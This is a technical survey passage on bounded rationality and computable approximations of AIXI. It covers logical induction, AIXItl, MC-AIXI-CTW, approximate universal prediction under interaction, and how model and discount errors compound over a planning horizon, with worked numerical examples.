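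These measures do not measure success, as the agent that sits out the first billion rounds shows. It needs about a billion states to count down the rounds, and the number it still needs falls by one each round until a single state is left, so its behavior converges after a billion rounds. Its distortion is zero from the start, because it never visits the same state twice during the countdown and every visit afterward has the same prospects. By this definition, its performance has converged before it has earned anything. The behavior and performance of an agent that always pulls B have both converged from the first round.

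Abel and colleagues prove that either kind of convergence can come first. They also raise a problem for the classical limit theorems. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects the estimates in smaller and smaller steps. The 1992 proof that it converges requires the steps to keep shrinking forever, but an agent with finitely many internal states can't represent infinitely many step sizes. Whether any finite version converges in the same sense is an open question. UCB1 has the same problem, because its pull counts grow without limit. This hardly matters in practice, since a 64-bit counter lasts about 585 years at a billion steps per second.

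### Reasoning about what one has not yet computed

The bet on π is also awkward for standard probability theory, because mathematics already fixes the digit. The laws of probability require that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable. Every truth of arithmetic follows, in the logician's sense, from "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfect Bayesian is as sure of every digit of π as of "1 + 1 = 2". In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set out to describe reasonable probabilities for someone who has not done the calculation.

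Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices on a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and each day the reasoner must buy and sell shares at its own prices while a slow process keeps proving theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose program runs in polynomial time can exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this standard.

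Many good properties follow. Suppose a simple program produces one true statement a day, and the proofs lengthen so fast that the proof process falls ever further behind. If the reasoner kept pricing these statements at 90 cents on the day they appear, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the 10-cent profit and repeat forever. So the prices of new statements on the day they appear must approach $1, long before their proofs arrive. Similarly, if certain very late decimal digits of π are unpredictable, the reasoner eventually assigns each a probability of about 10 percent of being a 7.

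The paper says that the reasoner learns such patterns "in a timely manner", which means only that for every tolerance there is some day after which the errors stay within it. The definition sets no limit on how late that day can be. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing the reasoner's beliefs on any finite number of days does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if every probability were set to zero on each of the first 1,000 days.

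No computable function can give, for every provable statement and every tolerance, a day after which the price stays within that tolerance of $1. With such a function, we could decide whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. The search would eventually find a proof if there is one. If there isn't, the price settles below $1, so for some tolerance it would eventually be too low after the stated day, which would show that the statement has no proof. But logicians proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide provability for theories of this strength.

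The proof for the paper's own algorithm does imply a limit on how much the reasoner can lose. The algorithm lists all traders, combines them into one large trader, and sets prices at which the combination never gains more than $1. Trader number k with a loss limit of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b) in the combination, and the others can offset its gains by at most $2, so its total gain never exceeds 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 20 with a loss limit of $1, that is about $6.3 million. If this trader gains 50 cents each time the reasoner makes a certain kind of mistake, the reasoner can make that kind of mistake at most about 12.6 million times. Like the bound for Solomonoff induction, this limits how many mistakes the reasoner makes, but not when it makes them.

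Number 20 is also very early on the list. If the list orders programs by length, a 20-bit program is around number one million, and the bound has more than 300,000 digits. A better-organized list would reduce the bound. Still, Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

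### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor has beliefs but does not choose actions. Oesterheld and colleagues extend the idea to an agent that faces a series of choices. In each round the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" must meet two conditions:

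- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average, in the limit.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it, and the total reward in those tests must fall short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

Together, these requirements prevent the agent from settling for less than it could reliably get. Suppose the agent can always take a sure reward of 0.6, and one hypothesis recommends this and predicts a reward of 0.6. The prediction is always correct, so the agent can't reject the hypothesis forever and must raise its estimates to at least 0.6. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. The same reasoning applies to repeated bets on distant digits of π. If the digits are unpredictable with the agent's computing power, it learns to bet on the digit when the sure alternative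 pays less than 0.5 and to take the sure payment when it pays more.

Unlike regret, the criterion counts only rewards the agent actually receives. Oesterheld and colleagues justify this with an offer in which one option pays 0.5 and the other pays 1 only if the agent's program chooses the first. A deterministic agent that takes the 0.5 always has a regret of 0.5, although it could never have collected the 1. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5. The theory covers only agents that care just about the current round, so it offers no protection against traps.

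An auction among the hypotheses produces such an agent. Each hypothesis starts with no money, and the one at position i on the list receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that overpromise run out of money, but each one's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can eventually afford another try.

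"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose one option always pays 0.5 and another always pays 0.6. The hypothesis at position 1 recommends the first option and promises 0.5. A single other hypothesis recommends the second and promises 0.6, and the rest promise nothing. If ties go to the hypothesis higher on the list, the better hypothesis can't win until its savings exceed 0.5:

| Position of the better hypothesis | Rounds before the agent tries it |
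|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 51 |
| 4 | 1,674 |
| 5 | about 151,000 |
| 10 | about 3 × 10²¹ |

At one round per second, the agent would take the worse option for more than 90 trillion years before trying the tenth hypothesis. The options themselves are easy to learn about, since a single try would be enough.

The allowance can be adjusted so that the agent tries hypotheses sooner. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), it tries the tenth hypothesis after about 660 rounds. But allowances also let hypotheses bid more than they earn. The proof bounds the agent's average overestimate by the total allowance divided by the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.012 with the original allowance and 0.1 with the larger one. The construction therefore has one useful guarantee at a finite time, but it concerns only the agent's estimates, and an agent could satisfy it by always estimating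 zero.

The agent also needs more computing power than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's next action, recommend a different one and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would then never test that hypothesis. Lattimore and Hutter used the same trick to make computable policies fail. The extra computation can be a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly.

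Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist", so they do not expect later work to fix the lack of a deadline. They write that an agent can only be required to learn over a series of problems. Bounded optimality does define the best use of a fixed machine, but it doesn't give the agent a method for finding that use.

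### The first 1,000 rounds

Consider an agent that pulls the worse machine, B, for 1,000 rounds and from then on does whatever a given definition demands. It loses 100 in those rounds. Some of the definitions rule this agent out, and others do not:

| Definition | Can the agent still qualify? |
|---|---|
| Satisficing | Yes, if the aspiration level is 0.4 or lower |
| Bounded optimality | No, if the score counts those rounds and a better program fits on the machine |
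| Asymptotic bounded optimality | Yes, because the worst-case version ignores environments below some complexity |
| Cost for leaving a default | No, if the default is a coin toss, since any budget then makes A at least as likely as B |
| Convergence of a finite agent | Yes, because it does not measure whether the agent does well |
| Logical induction | Yes, in the sense that beliefs on the first 1,000 days can be arbitrary |
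| Bounded inductive rationality | Yes, if the early rounds do not affect later ones |

The two definitions that exclude the agent both assume knowledge that the others do not. The cost-based account assumes the agent can evaluate each option it considers, and bounded optimality assumes the designer knows how likely each environment is.

With that knowledge, bounded optimality can give a specific guarantee. Suppose the designer knows that one machine pays with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.4, but considers each equally likely to be the better one. The regularized greedy rule tuned for 1,000 steps loses about 6 in this bandit. The rule is a very small program, so on any computer that can run it, a bounded-optimal program for the 1,000-step task loses no more than that on average.

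## Replacing an ideal agent with an approximation

One can start from a real machine and look for the best program it can run, as in bounded optimality, or start from an ideal agent such as AIXI and replace the parts that no machine can run. Theorems about the ideal agent do not necessarily hold for the approximation. The approximation may still need an impractical amount of computation, or it may need little computation and be accurate in familiar situations but wrong in exactly the situations its own plans lead to.

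### What a computer can approximate

AIXI's predictions depend on all the programs that fit its history. No general method can identify these programs, because a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print the right history later. A computer can only run more programs for longer, which raises its estimate of a history's probability toward the true value, but nobody can tell how far below it the estimate still is.

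Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call a quantity limit computable if some program produces a series of answers that converges to the right one. A user can stop such a program at any time and take its latest answer. They argue that an ideal agent must be limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research, and they prove that AIXI, as usually defined, is not limit computable.

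There are two problems. When two actions have exactly the same value, either would do, but the program may never settle on one because the order of their estimated values can keep changing. With an infinite horizon, the usual definition of value counts only futures in which the environment keeps producing observations forever, which makes the value harder to compute.

Leike and Hutter solve the first problem by accepting any action whose value is within ε of the best, and the second by defining value one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit computable. But its program doesn't indicate when its answer has become good enough, so the agent may have to wait arbitrarily long before each action. It may also need an unlimited number of actions to learn.

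### AIXItl

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2007) describes AIXItl, an agent that limits the time it takes to choose each action by considering only programs that are at most l bits long and compute for at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward its own behavior will earn. AIXItl takes the action from the program with the highest estimate.

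A program could be selected because it overestimates its own reward, so AIXItl admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their expected reward under AIXI's mixture. Before its first action, AIXItl checks whether each string of a fixed length is such a proof. If a program runs out of time on a step, AIXItl sets its estimate for that step to zero.

Hutter proved that, at every step, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any admissible program. Unlike the limit theorems, this result holds from the first action. However, AIXItl's computation time per action is of order t × 2ˡ, because it may have to run every program of up to l bits.

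When l is 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, 2ˡ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. If each program may use a million operations per action, AIXItl needs about 1.27 × 10³⁶ operations to choose one action. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would take 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. Increasing l by one bit doubles the time.

The search for proofs takes even longer, on the order of p² × 2ᵖ operations for proofs of p bits, and a proof about a program has to be longer than the program. For p = 500, which is only about 60 characters, the search takes about 10¹⁵⁶ operations. AIXItl does this search only once, so its contribution to the average time per action goes to zero as the number of actions goes to infinity.

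Even if computation time didn't matter, the guarantee would be weaker than it sounds, because it compares the rewards that programs claim. A program that always claims zero is trivially admissible, but one that acts very well is never selected if there is no short proof of how well it performs. Hutter also points out that AIXItl may switch programs in the middle of a plan. The new program may continue the plan badly, just as chess players usually find it hard to continue a game that someone else has begun.

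### Hutter's "fastest" algorithm

A different construction removes the factor 2ˡ, at least for problems with an exact specification. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that spends 10 percent of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time bound. It spends another 10 percent computing those bounds for the input at hand, and the remaining 80 percent running the program with the best bound so far. For any program that provably solves the problem within time t(x) on input x, the algorithm needs at most

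5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c.

Neither c nor d depends on the input. So if the bound is quick to compute, then on large enough inputs the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest provably correct program.

The constants include all the computation needed to find that program. Hutter gives d as 40 × 2^(length of the program + length of its time bound) and c as roughly 80 × p² × 2ᵖ, where p is the length of the proof in bits. For a 100-bit program with a 50-bit time bound and a 500-bit proof, d is about 6 × 10⁴⁶ and c is about 10¹⁵⁸. Schmidhuber (2002), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, remarks that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, "do not even make sense within this universe".

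Hutter himself calls the constants tremendous and presents the result partly as a warning about notation that leaves constants out. He gives the example of a matrix multiplication method that had a better growth rate but such a large constant that the ordinary method was faster at every size that came up in practice.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) described the first approximation of AIXI that ran on an ordinary computer. They replaced AIXI's two uncomputable parts separately and did not try to cover all programs. The paper appeared in a journal in 2011, and the agent is now mainly of historical interest.

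The agent encodes its history as bits and predicts each new bit from at most the 96 bits before it. A tree specifies which recent bits matter in which situation. Using context tree weighting (the CTW in the agent's name), it averages over all trees up to the maximum depth, giving simpler trees more weight. The time this takes is proportional to the depth of the tree and does not increase as the history grows.

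The agent plans by sampling possible futures from its own model and gradually building a tree of them. It uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, like UCB1, to decide which actions to examine further. It looks only 2 to 12 steps ahead, depending on the task.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems. In Tiger, for example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other, and the agent can pay to listen before it opens one. These are the resources it needed for near-optimal play on five of the tasks:

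| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per move | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

On most tasks, a simpler planner that builds no tree did about as well. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen while seated and then stand up before opening a door. There the simpler planner averaged −0.97.

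The learning curves matched or exceeded those of two earlier learning agents on every task, but they don't show the reward the agent earned while learning. Veness and colleagues let the agent explore largely at random, then switched exploration off and measured its reward over the next 5,000 steps. In tic-tac-toe, the agent was still choosing 61 percent of its moves at random after 500,000 steps, so its reward up to that point was far lower than the curve shows.

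The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with experience and search time.

Veness and colleagues name two main limitations of their agent. It does badly when recent bits are poor predictors of what comes next, as with images or sound. It also can't look far enough ahead to see the benefit of most exploration. An ideal Bayesian agent works out for itself when exploring is worthwhile, but the designers of this one had to add random moves.

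### A computable AIQI

Kim and Lee built a computable version of AIQI, the agent that predicts its own future reward for each action and does no planning. Their version, AIQI-CTW, makes these predictions with context tree weighting. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the old tasks, with eight runs each. One is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with it. Another is a 4-by-4 grid in which the agent cannot see where it is.

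AIQI-CTW earned more reward for the same computing time on all three tasks. Kim and Lee report the results as curves of average reward and give no table of scores. The older agent also ran with much less experience or search than it had needed for near-optimal play:

| Task | MC-AIXI-CTW's near-optimal score in the original tests | Steps and simulations per move behind that score | Steps and simulations per move in 2026 |
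|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 and 5,000 | 10,000 and 200 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 and 250 | 10,000 and 200 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 and 500 | 10,000 and 40 |

AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps on each task, which was feasible because it does not search. The comparison therefore favors AIQI-CTW when computing time is limited, but not necessarily when experience is. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally when given orders of magnitude more computation.

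The experiments do not test AIQI's optimality theorem either. AIQI-CTW predicted over 2 to 12 steps and used 9 or 13 levels of reward, far fewer than the 986 steps and 20,000 levels in the earlier example.

### Accurate in training, wrong in planning

Context trees are one substitute for the ideal mixture, and a neural network trained on recorded interactions could be another. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, asks what happens when an agent plans with a predictor that predicts its training data almost as well as the ideal mixture does.

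Suppose a policy collects the training data, and let η be the predictor's expected extra loss on that data compared with the ideal mixture, in bits per episode. If η is zero, the predictor agrees with the ideal mixture on all histories that policy can produce, but its predictions on other histories can be arbitrary.

Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between left and right, followed by a single reward of 0 or 1. The probability of a reward of 1 is 0.25 after twenty lefts and 0.5 after any other sequence. The predictor is right about every sequence except twenty lefts, for which it predicts 0.75. If the training data come from random choices, twenty lefts occur about once in a million episodes, so η is less than a millionth of a bit. But an agent that plans with this predictor chooses twenty lefts every time, because that sequence has the highest predicted reward. Its expected reward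 is therefore 0.25, when any other sequence would give 0.5.

Suwandi measures this risk with a coverage coefficient, κ. For every situation and action, Suwandi divides the probability that the agent reaches the situation and takes the action by the corresponding probability for the data-collecting policy. κ is the largest of these ratios. It is 1 if the two policies are the same, about a million (2²⁰) in the example, and infinite if the agent ever does something that the data-collecting policy never does.

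Rare environments cause a similar problem. In a universal mixture, an environment whose shortest program is K bits long has a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so errors in that environment hardly affect the average loss. Suwandi proves that the predictor's total squared error in such an environment is at most

2 ln 2 × (K + κ × η × 2ᴷ).

The first term remains even for the ideal mixture, because the mixture must still learn which environment it is in. The second term comes from the approximation.

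With K = 20, η = 0.001 and κ = 1, so that the agent behaves exactly as the data-collecting policy did, the penalty term is 0.001 × 1,048,576, or about 1,049, and the whole bound is about 1,480. Since the squared error of a single prediction is at most 2, the bound is vacuous for any episode shorter than about 740 steps. (A sharper version in the same paper lowers this to about 470.) Without approximation error, the total would stay below 14 for an episode of any length.

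An example shows how a loss of a thousandth of a bit can permit so much error. Suppose the environment first produces a distinctive string that appears in one of every 2²⁰ training episodes, and then produces only zeros. A predictor could match the ideal mixture everywhere else but give each of the next 1,048 zeros a probability of one half. Each of those predictions adds at most one bit of loss, in about one episode in a million, so the average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. Someone who looked only at the training loss would probably not notice the error.

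Suwandi uses a construction of this kind to prove that the penalty is unavoidable in the worst case. Within a single universal mixture, infinitely many computable environments allow errors of order κ × η × 2ᴷ over long enough episodes. Computable predictors can also err this badly, but the proof uses a different predictor for each environment and episode length and doesn't limit how slow or complicated that predictor is.

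For an environment with a complexity of 100 bits, the factor 2ᴷ is 1.27 × 10³⁰, the same as the factor in AIXItl's computing time. A learned predictor avoids the computation AIXItl would need for generality, but to guarantee accuracy in every environment of that complexity, its training loss would have to be within about 10⁻³⁰ bits of the ideal.

The two kinds of rarity multiply only if the agent has already seen evidence of which environment it is in by the time it makes a prediction on a rarely explored path. If all environments look alike until the end of the episode, the factor 2ᴷ disappears and only κ remains.

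### From prediction errors to lost reward

An agent can have a poor predictor and still choose well, if the errors do not affect its choices. Suwandi therefore also bounds the error in a policy's value, with the total reward of an episode scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any number c of at least 1, the error is at most

δ(c) + √(0.35 × c × η),

where δ(c) is the probability that the agent enters a situation it reaches more than c times as often as the data-collecting policy did. One can choose whichever c gives the best bound. At η = 0.001, the second term is 0.019 for c = 1, 0.19 for c = 100 and above 1, and so vacuous, once c exceeds about 2,900. In the example with 20 choices, the best bound is 0.52, and the actual error is 0.5.

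Neither term can be dropped. If the agent has probability δ of taking an action that is absent from the data, the predictor may be completely wrong about that action, and the value is then off by δ even when η = 0. The square root is needed because two options may be almost equally good. A predictor that overestimates the worse one just enough to reverse their order causes a loss proportional to the square root of η, so η must be four times smaller to halve the bound on this loss.

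The reward lost by planning with the predictor is at most the sum of its errors for the policy the agent chose and for the best policy, plus any shortfall in the planning itself. If every other policy is worse than the best by a clear margin, a small enough error causes no loss. For example, with a finite set of policies, a margin of 0.1 and η = 0.001, the agent still picks a best policy as long as κ is at most 7.

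The planning bound has no factor 2ᴷ because it concerns average reward over the whole mixture. In a particular environment, the agent can do much worse than an exact Bayesian planner even when the average loss is zero. Since the benchmark is the best policy under the mixture, a bad prior harms performance as much as before.

These are worst-case results, and MC-AIXI-CTW did much better in practice. Random exploration on the 4-by-4 grid produces a given sequence of 12 moves about once in 4¹² tries, or 17 million. For a 12-move plan, κ can be that large, which makes the planning bound vacuous unless η is below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Yet the agent played almost optimally after 25,000 steps. It uses context trees to apply what it learns to every history that ends in the same relevant bits, whereas Suwandi's coefficient treats each full history separately. How well a real agent does on unfamiliar paths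 depends on whether its model generalizes correctly, which none of these bounds measures.

Suwandi also proves that if the mixture contains every computable sequence, no single computable predictor can keep η bounded for episodes of every length. This kind of guarantee is therefore available at a chosen horizon, but no fixed computable predictor can satisfy it in the limit.

### Do powerful learners converge to AIXI?

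In July 2026, AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organization, announced a research program based on the belief that long-horizon reinforcement learners "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. If so, theorems about AIXI would help predict how future systems behave. The lab concedes that the claim needs to be more rigorous, and is unsure how closely and by what path such systems would converge. Its open questions include how limits on computation affect a learner's preference for simple explanations, and how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

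A commenter on the announcement found it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to think that AI systems trained by the usual methods follow such a sequence. AIXI takes its reward as given and maximizes it, whereas developers use reward as a signal to produce the behavior they want. The commenter argued that developers have settled on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning in short episodes because the signal works fairly well that way, and that they will move to longer horizons only if the signal keeps working.

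The lab's replies in the discussion do not settle this. When asked whether it would have to work with approximations of AIXI, the lab said yes, but added that it would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and, if anything, would advocate against it. In another reply, the lab asserted that "the best known AIXI approximation is LLMs" (large language models) and said it aimed to develop a theory of what LLMs do. This claim is about today's models, and the lab gave no evidence in that reply about where further training leads.

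The commenter's distinction seems right. AIXItl approaches AIXI, in some sense that Hutter leaves open, as its limits on time, program length and proof length grow, but nobody could run it at any interesting size. *From AGI to ASI* likewise places universal AI at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence, which describes a theoretical endpoint, not the route that training takes. Language models learn by minimizing prediction loss, as the ideal mixture does. But Suwandi notes that low loss on unrelated text does not show that η is small for an agent's interactions, and even a small η gives little information about paths that the training data rarely cover.

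The phrase "some version of AIXI" is also too broad, because by Leike's theorem on dogmatic priors, every agent with a deterministic policy exactly matches some version of AIXI over a finite run. Testing the claim would require fixing the prior in advance and then checking whether successive systems come closer to the AIXI with that prior, including in situations far from their training data.

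## How small errors grow with the planning horizon

A model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the situations that an agent's own plans lead to. Even if no prediction is ever off by more than a small amount, the agent can lose most of the available reward, because small errors compound over a long plan. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) calculate how much an agent can lose through small errors in its beliefs, choices, reward function and discount factor. They also show that imperfect choices can do far more damage if the agent can rewrite its own policy.

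Value here, as in the sources, is the plain discounted sum of rewards, not multiplied by 1 − γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent's value is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

### Errors in choices and rewards

An ε-optimizer's choice is worth at most ε less than the best one available. If this holds in every situation the agent can reach, its loss is at most ε at any time.

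An agent may also choose perfectly but for slightly wrong rewards. If its reward function is off by at most ε, it can overrate its chosen policy by ε per step and underrate the best policy by the same amount. Its total loss is then at most

2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of 100 at γ = 0.99 and 0.2 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, or 2 percent at any horizon.

The condition is demanding because the error has to stay below ε in every possible history. One square in Aslanides's maze makes every reward read as the maximum. The reward there can be off by as much as 1, and the bound is vacuous once the error reaches 0.5.

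### Errors in beliefs

A belief error of ε means that, after any history and action, the agent's probability for any event at the next step is within ε of the true probability. The overlap between the agent's predicted distribution over futures and the true one can shrink by a factor of 1 − ε with every step. An error of 0.01 hardly matters over one step, but it can reduce the overlap to about a half after 69 steps and to about 5 percent after 299.

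For a single policy, the agent can therefore misjudge the value by up to 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves that no smaller bound is possible. In its example, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, but the agent believes that at each step the rewards have probability ε of stopping for good. The agent in effect discounts twice, by γ because of its preferences and by 1 − ε because of its false belief. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it estimates a value of about 50 when the true value is 100. An older bound, which added up the errors of all the steps, grows so fast with the horizon that it soon exceeds the largest possible value.

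As with rewards, the error counts double when the agent compares policies, so the bound on its loss is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.01, the agent can lose up to 1.65 out of 10 at γ = 0.9, so it is still guaranteed more than 80 percent of the available value. At γ = 0.99, it can lose up to 99.5 out of 100, so the guarantee is almost empty.

An example adapted from Tětek and colleagues shows that large losses can occur. A machine yields a reward of 1 per step until it breaks permanently. Careful handling never breaks it, while careless handling breaks it with a probability of 2 percent per step. The agent believes that the probability is 1 percent either way, so it sees no difference and may handle the machine carelessly forever. It then loses about 66 out of 100 in expected discounted reward at γ = 0.99, and about 1.5 out of 10 at γ = 0.9.

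Random errors don't necessarily cancel out. Tětek and colleagues consider a similar environment in which each predicted probability is randomly too high or too low by 0.01. Their formula still gives an average loss of about 11 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. The agent picks whichever plan looks best, and a plan often looks best because the errors happen to make its predicted value too high.

The accuracy an agent needs therefore rises steeply with its horizon. This bound guarantees a loss of at most 10 percent only if the belief error stays below about 0.006 at γ = 0.9 and below about 0.0005 at γ = 0.99.

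### The price of impatience

An agent with a poor model can limit the effect of its model's errors by planning with a lower discount factor than the one its designer cares about. It then gives little weight to the distant future, where its predictions are worst, but it may pass up large rewards that come later.

Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.99 but the agent plans with 0.9. At γ = 0.9, half of the total weight falls on roughly the first 6.6 steps. The agent therefore assigns the same value to an option that pays 1 per step for that long and then nothing as to one that pays nothing for that long and then 1 per step forever. At the correct discount factor, the first option is worth 6.4 and the second 93.6. An agent that takes the first gives up 87.2 of the 93.6 it could have had, even though its choice is optimal under the discount factor it uses.

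Tětek and colleagues prove that this is the worst case. If γ is the agent's discount factor, γ\* the correct one, and h = −1/log₂ γ the number of steps after which the agent's weights have halved, the loss is at most about

(2γ\*ʰ − 1)/(1 − γ\*).

The formula in the paper's summary omits the minus sign in h, although the derivation includes it. The minus sign is correct because with it, when γ = γ\*, the factor γ\*ʰ is one half and the loss is zero, as it should be. Without it, an agent with the right discount factor could lose three times the maximum value.

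To see whether impatience is worth its price, we need a bound for both errors together. Tětek and colleagues add the separate bounds, but the sum can be too low, because a reward lost far in the future counts for more at the correct discount factor than at the agent's. The last column of this table instead solves their worst-case problem with both errors included, for a correct discount factor of 0.99 and a belief error of 0.01:

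| Discount factor used for planning | Largest loss from impatience alone | Bound with both errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 99.5 |
| 0.975 | 52 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 75 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 87 | 90 |

The guarantee is best when the agent plans over a somewhat shorter horizon than the designer would like. Even then, it allows a loss of up to 81 out of 100, so experiments are needed to measure how much a shorter horizon helps in practice.

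### Matching the horizon to the data

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate a model of an MDP from data and follow the best policy under that model. They argue that a short horizon helps by limiting overfitting, which means mistaking noise in the data for a real pattern. An agent with a discount factor of zero takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so if the rewards are known, only one policy can look optimal (barring ties), whatever transitions it estimates. As the discount factor approaches 1, many policies can look optimal, each under some estimate of the transitions. In an MDP with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can.

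Their bound on the loss has two terms. The first measures the loss from impatience and falls as the planning discount factor rises. The second measures the effect of estimation errors, which rises with the planning discount factor and falls with the number of samples. The bound is not much use as a guide to actual losses. For an MDP of this size with 25 samples of each state-action pair, it never drops below 99.7 out of 100 (at 95 percent confidence).

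Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. For each MDP, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions. They planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and judged every resulting policy at 0.99. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. At a tolerance of 0.05, this is an effective horizon of 4 to 7 steps, compared with 299 steps at 0.99.

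Random MDPs probably understate the best planning horizon. Every action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice soon fade and planning far ahead gains little. Such a short horizon could be disastrous in an environment with traps.

A second experiment gave the agent an exact simulator but limited computation. In RockSample, a standard test problem, the agent planned its moves by sampling possible futures, much as MC-AIXI-CTW does. Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples per move rose from 5,000 to 100,000. With few samples, a deep search tree gives poor estimates even if the simulator is perfect.

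The best horizon depends on the true environment, which the agent doesn't know. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the horizon by cross-validation. The agent splits its data into three parts, plans with a model built from two, and evaluates the plan on a model built from the third. In tests on 10,000 random MDPs, this did nearly as well as the best of three fixed discount factors at each amount of data. No single fixed value did well at every amount. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, based on a learned estimate of how far the model's errors accumulate from there.

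Later work examined which environments suit short plans. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) showed that even with an accurate model, the structure of the rewards and transitions limits how much reward an agent can lose by planning over a short horizon. For example, planning ahead achieves little if actions barely affect the next state. *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* (2025) considers agents that receive forecasts of the next K steps. The part of its bound that comes from the limited forecast length shrinks in proportion to γᴷ, so even short forecasts can provide much of the benefit.

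Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found that planning over a short horizon also loses less reward when an agent cannot see the full state. They took 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states and merged states so that the agent could tell fewer of them apart. As more states were merged, the agent's best policy tended to stop changing at a lower discount factor. When all states looked the same, an agent that considered only the next reward was optimal. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With exact sensors, agents with the longest horizon did best. With moderate sensor noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task at any horizon.

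### Planning with learned neural models

Recent agents often plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of their actions. *HaM-World* (2026) varied how far such an agent looked ahead in four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps in every task. When the agent looked 20 steps ahead instead of its usual 6, its reward fell by 8.8 to 85.8 percent in three of the four tasks, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. Because the agent makes a new plan after every real observation, it never needs to predict the whole task accurately.

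Agents can also fail on distant goals because of their planning objective rather than compounding errors. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), an agent using the published objective reached 94 percent of near goals but only 26 percent of goals four times as far away. With the same model but an objective that estimated the time needed to reach the goal, the agent succeeded 98 percent of the time at both distances. On another model, whose predictions drifted further from real states, the new objective led to success only 34 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a simpler objective.

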